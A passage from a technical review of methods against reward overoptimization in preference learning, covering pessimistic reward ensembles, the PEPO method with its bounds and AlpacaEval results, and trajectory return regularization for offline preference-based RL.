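| 10 | 1.97 | 1.95 |
| 1 | 1.69 | 1.50 |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | −3.00 |

As b grows, the effective reward approaches the mean of 2, and as b shrinks, it approaches the minimum of 1. The approximation is exact for normally distributed rewards, and it becomes Coste and colleagues' variance rule if the multiplier on the variance can be chosen freely. Hahami and colleagues recommend the approximation for small ensembles because finer features of the distribution are hard to estimate from so few members. But at b = 0.1, it gives a reward of −3 to a response that no network scored below 1. With five members, the variance estimate alone has a relative error of about 71%, so the recommendation is even riskier when b is small.

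Using network i alone, the policy would multiply the reference probability by exp(r(i)/b). With the effective reward, the multiplier is the harmonic mean of these factors, so one low score reduces the multiplier sharply, while one high score barely raises it.

Part of the worst-case guarantee remains. If one of the K networks gives the correct score, the effective reward exceeds the true reward by at most b · log K, which is 1.1 for three networks at b = 1. If none of them does, protection against overestimating the reward depends on whether the spread of the scores reflects the actual uncertainty. The Bradley–Terry loss doesn't help with this, because it treats a preference that annotators hold with 51% confidence the same as one they hold with 99%.

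Tying the adversary's penalty to the KL weight is a convenience, as Hahami and colleagues acknowledge when they allow a separate multiplier. The KL weight limits how far the policy moves, while the adversary's penalty reflects doubt about the rewards, and there is no statistical reason for them to be equal. The paper's Bayesian derivation gives the opposite sign, +b · log E[exp(r/b)], which is 2.31 in the example and favors uncertainty. A learner maximizing only expected reward would use the plain mean.

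The paper contains no training runs, so it doesn't show whether the formula beats a tuned KL penalty. It implies that how pessimistic an ensemble is matters little under a strong penalty, because all the rules then approach the mean.

### Policies trained on separate data

One way to make the members' errors less alike is to train each member on different data. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) does this with policies instead of reward models. Its method, PEPO, splits the comparisons into equal parts, trains one policy on each part with a modified DPO loss, and combines the policies by favouring responses on which they agree. In outline, a response's final probability is proportional to the lowest probability that any member gives it. Suppose A and C are the only possible responses,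 and three members give C probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1. The lowest probabilities are then 0.1 for C and 0.2 for A, so the combined policy produces C a third of the time. Averaging the members' probabilities would produce C 53% of the time.

Splitting the data limits the effect of a bad response winning by chance. Suppose a bad response D wins the only comparison in which it appears. In an ordinary ensemble, every member trains on that comparison and may learn to favour D. In PEPO, only one member trains on it, and because PEPO takes the minimum across members, any of the others can keep D's score low. The same happens to a good response with a single win. Splitting does not correct errors that all parts of the data share, such as a preference among annotators for long answers.

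The modified loss addresses a problem also found in pessimistic games, where cautious estimates of A's chance of beating B and B's chance of beating A add up to less than 1. A Bradley–Terry model requires them to add up to 1, so Barla and colleagues use a version that allows ties. In their analysis, the correction corresponds to the change in log-odds from adding two comparisons but no wins. If A wins 7 of 10 comparisons, this lowers A's estimated chance from 70% to 58% and B's from 30% to 25%.

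PEPO keeps the most valuable part of the theory, in that its guarantee requires coverage of the target policy only. With high probability, the penalised loss is at most of order

min{√(C · M/n), η · C_∞ · M/n}, where M = e^R · N_x · N_a² · log(1/δ).

C is the average ratio of a response's probability under the target policy to its probability under the data-collecting policy, taken over the target's own responses. C_∞ is the largest such ratio, R is the largest reward, and N_x and N_a are the numbers of prompts and responses. The method doesn't require C or the probabilities under the data-collecting policy, which are often unavailable because a proprietary model wrote the responses.

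But the analysis is tabular, so it treats every prompt and response as unrelated to every other. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷ responses of ten tokens, and the bound contains the square of that number. The theorem also requires 43 members even with one prompt, 100 responses and δ = 0.05, while two or three work best in the experiments. The theorem explains why the minimum helps but can't account for the results on language models. Barla and colleagues name the extension beyond the tabular case as the main open question.

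They criticise Liu and colleagues' theorem for requiring a known policy that the data cover well. This objection is weaker in practice because the supervised loss needs only samples of preferred responses, which any preference dataset contains. They also compare rates inconsistently, stating in one place that the number of comparisons Liu and colleagues' method needs grows like C² and in another that it grows like C⁴. The derivation above supports C².

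The experiments used UltraFeedback, a dataset whose responses come from various models, including GPT-4. The table shows win rates against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2, with each method at its best epoch. χ²PO is a variant of DPO with a χ² penalty. The last column shows DPO with Liu and colleagues' supervised term.

| Starting model | PEPO | χ²PO | DPO with supervised term |
|---|---|---|---|
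| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 76.1 ± 1.5 | 70.7 ± 1.6 | 69.7 ± 1.6 |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 87.2 ± 1.2 | 82.8 ± 1.3 | 72.4 ± 1.6 |

Plain DPO improved for a few epochs and then got much worse, while PEPO levelled off once it had enough members. Stopping DPO at its lowest validation loss did not solve the problem, because its answers were best at a different point. Adding more members than necessary made PEPO worse on two of the models, since each member learned from less data.

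This is the strongest language-model evidence for a worst-case rule among these methods, because the competitors were also designed to prevent overoptimization. But the main comparison with DPO varies the number of members but not the KL weight, so it doesn't show how much of the gain a retuned weight could match. PEPO also needs more compute during generation, because every member has to score the text. Exact sampling from the combined policy gave the highest win rate but was slow, so the large experiments combine the members token by token.

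### A result from control tasks

In robot control, an overestimated reward can also mislead value-based methods that join the first half of one recorded trajectory to the second half of another, because a single inflated reward can make the combination look better than anything in the data. *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) counters this by training the policy to imitate recorded trajectories, conditioned on their total learned reward. A second term in the objective favours actions with high estimated value, and its weight grows during training.

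Across nine datasets of simulated walking and running with human labels, the method averaged 82.9, compared with 77.4 for the best earlier method and 78.3 for a baseline that Tu and colleagues adapted. Their theorem covers a different procedure, which builds a likelihood version space and optimizes against the worst reward model in it. The algorithm they trained does neither, and instead of taking the minimum of its reward networks, it normalizes each one and averages them. The scores are therefore stronger evidence for staying close to whole recorded trajectories than for using a worst-case reward. Keeping the weight on estimated value constant, instead of letting it grow, lowered the average to 79.6.
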